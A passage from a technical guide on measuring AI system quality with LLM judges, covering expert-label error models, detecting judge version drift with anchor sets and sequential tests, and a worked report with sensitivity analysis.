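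The Dawid–Skene model, which an earlier section applied to judges, can also estimate each expert's error rates without an adjudicator. When three experts label the same outputs, there are eight possible patterns of votes. The shares of these patterns sum to one, so they provide seven independent numbers, just enough to determine the true score and each expert's sensitivity and specificity. The model assumes that the experts' errors are independent and that a correct label exists. Where experts disagree over values or taste, it makes more sense to report the share who would accept an output.

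Sometimes the judge and the reference labels apply different standards. Jiapeng Li found that GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at retail customer service, although the official scoring put GPT-4o 9.0 points behind. The written policy prohibited agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude often broke this rule, and many of the judge's rejections cited it, but the official scoring did not include it. An evaluator has to decide which standard counts before anyone starts labelling.

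### When the judge or the outputs change

A paired sample shows how one judge, with one prompt, performs on one kind of output. If the provider updates the judge and the evaluator uses old verdicts for the paired sample but new ones for the large set, the judge's bias no longer cancels between the two averages. Suppose the new version passes 81% of the large set, four percentage points more than the old one. The tuned estimate then rises from 0.711 to 0.733, although the outputs have not changed.

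Newer judges are not reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges from two model families on four datasets. Only two of 18 single-step upgrades made the judge measurably more accurate after correction for multiple tests. Both were upgrades from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what else an upgrade can change by having old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals.

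| Upgrade | Main change | Their remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores rose by a third of a standard deviation | Recalibrate |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | Rescore everything |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | Don't use the new judge |

The Mistral upgrade also replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on a few dozen labelled examples, using about 200 calls, before relying on it. Their thresholds need further testing because they chose those thresholds after seeing much of the data. A small test may also measure the size of a change inaccurately. For the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the small test showed a shift of 0.45 standard deviations, but rescoring the larger pool showed 0.73.

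An evaluator who only wants an average score has an easier remedy, because the expert labels remain valid when the judge changes. If the new judge scores both the 200 labelled outputs and the large set, its bias cancels out of the estimate again, even if it is much worse than the old judge. A judge that gives every output the same score gets no weight, and the effective sample size falls to 200.

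New outputs are harder to handle because they need new expert labels. In Jiapeng Li's coding data, the judges accepted failed attempts by stronger agents more often than failed attempts by weaker ones on the same tasks. Labels from an old version would therefore tend to understate how lenient the judge is towards a stronger new version. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old version raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. New users have a similar effect if they make different requests.

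Two small samples can show which kind of change has occurred. One is a fixed set of expert-labelled outputs, called *anchors*, which the evaluator repeatedly sends to the judge. The other is a continuing paired sample. Each week, the evaluator draws a few new outputs at random, and both the experts and the judge assess them.

| Judge's verdicts on anchors | Expert–judge gap on new outputs | Likely cause | Response |
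|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | May shift | The judge changed | Rerun it on both sets |
| Steady | Shifts | Outputs, users or experts' standards changed | Collect new labels |
| Steady | Steady, but experts accept more or fewer | The system's quality changed | Report the new score |

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested anchors on simulated streams of 1,200 items, using a real switch between two Gemini versions. With 200 anchors and one rerun after every fifth item, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rerun after every twentieth item, it detected the switch in 7% of runs.

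Repeating an ordinary significance test after each result adds another chance of a false alarm every time. In Yitao Li's data, this raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset. The alternative works like a bet that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and after each rerun the evaluator multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if the judge hasn't changed. In that case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks.

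Anchors can't reveal problems that appear only on new outputs, so the continuing paired sample is still necessary, but it detects changes slowly. In the running example, the gap between label and verdict has a standard deviation of 0.43. Twenty new pairs a week would give 200 after ten weeks, and comparing them with the original 200 would detect a 12-point change in the judge's bias 80% of the time. Smaller changes would often go unnoticed. The money spent on the new pairs also provides labels for the next estimate.

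Verdicts can also differ between runs without any announced update. When Jiapeng Li resubmitted 100 code changes to three judges, each repeated between 86% and 91% of its verdicts. An evaluator should therefore run the old judge twice to learn how much variation is normal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the judge's version and pass threshold with each sample so the evaluator can trace a later change in the pass rate to its cause.

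### A report for the running example

The report should let a reader recalculate the estimate and see its assumptions. The table applies when each prompt has one answer and the judge version stayed the same throughout.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Share of all the model's answers in the sampling period that the expert panel would accept |
| Sampling | 10,000 answers for the judge alone and a separate 200 for experts and judge, both simple random samples; one answer per prompt; no missing labels |
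| Expert labels | One expert per answer, who did not see the verdict; error rate not measured |
| Judge | One fixed version and prompt for all 10,200 verdicts; none unreadable |
| Paired table | 126 good and passed, 14 good and failed, 24 bad and passed, 36 bad and failed |
| Experts only | 0.700 (95% interval 0.636 to 0.764) |
| Judge only, uncorrected | 0.770 (0.762 to 0.778, sampling error only); measured bias +5.0 points, standard error 3.1 |
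| Combined | 0.711 (0.657 to 0.765) |
| Effective sample size | 276 expert labels, compared with 200 actual ones |
| Method | Tuned difference estimator with a weight of 0.55, estimated from the same 200 labels; normal interval; no prior |

The entry on unreadable verdicts is based on a reporting list by Yang and colleagues, who saw the need for it in their own experiment. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points when two judges debated their verdicts. But the software had counted any unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A without recording that it had done so, so the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

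A sensitivity analysis then shows whether the conclusion depends on a debatable choice. Suppose the evaluator requires the whole 95% interval for the model's score to lie above 0.65. The right discount on the judge's results is uncertain, so the table includes other priors that an evaluator might have used.

| Analysis | Estimate | 95% interval | Above 0.65? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, as reported | 0.711 | 0.657 to 0.765 | Yes |
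| Experts only | 0.700 | 0.636 to 0.764 | No |
| Prior on judge bias, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.721 | 0.667 to 0.774 | Yes |
| Prior on judge bias, standard deviation 0.09 | 0.708 | 0.648 to 0.768 | No |
| Power prior, exponent 0.001 | 0.701 | 0.640 to 0.763 | No |
| Power prior, exponent 0.01 | 0.722 | 0.671 to 0.772 | Yes |
| Power prior, exponent 0.1 | 0.758 | 0.734 to 0.782 | Yes |
| Combined, corrected for 5% expert error | 0.734 | 0.674 to 0.794 | Yes |
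| Combined, if there were five answers per prompt | 0.711 | 0.631 to 0.791 | No |

The model passes in the reported analysis, but only by 0.007, and it fails under a slightly more cautious prior. The power prior with an exponent of 0.1 gives the most confident pass, mainly because it gives the judgements of a judge with a measured five-point bias the same weight as 1,000 expert labels. If the evaluator had planned for 300 labels and got the same estimate, the lower end of the interval would have been about 0.667. The evaluator should choose the method, the number of labels and the threshold before seeing results, since anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the row with the answer they prefer.
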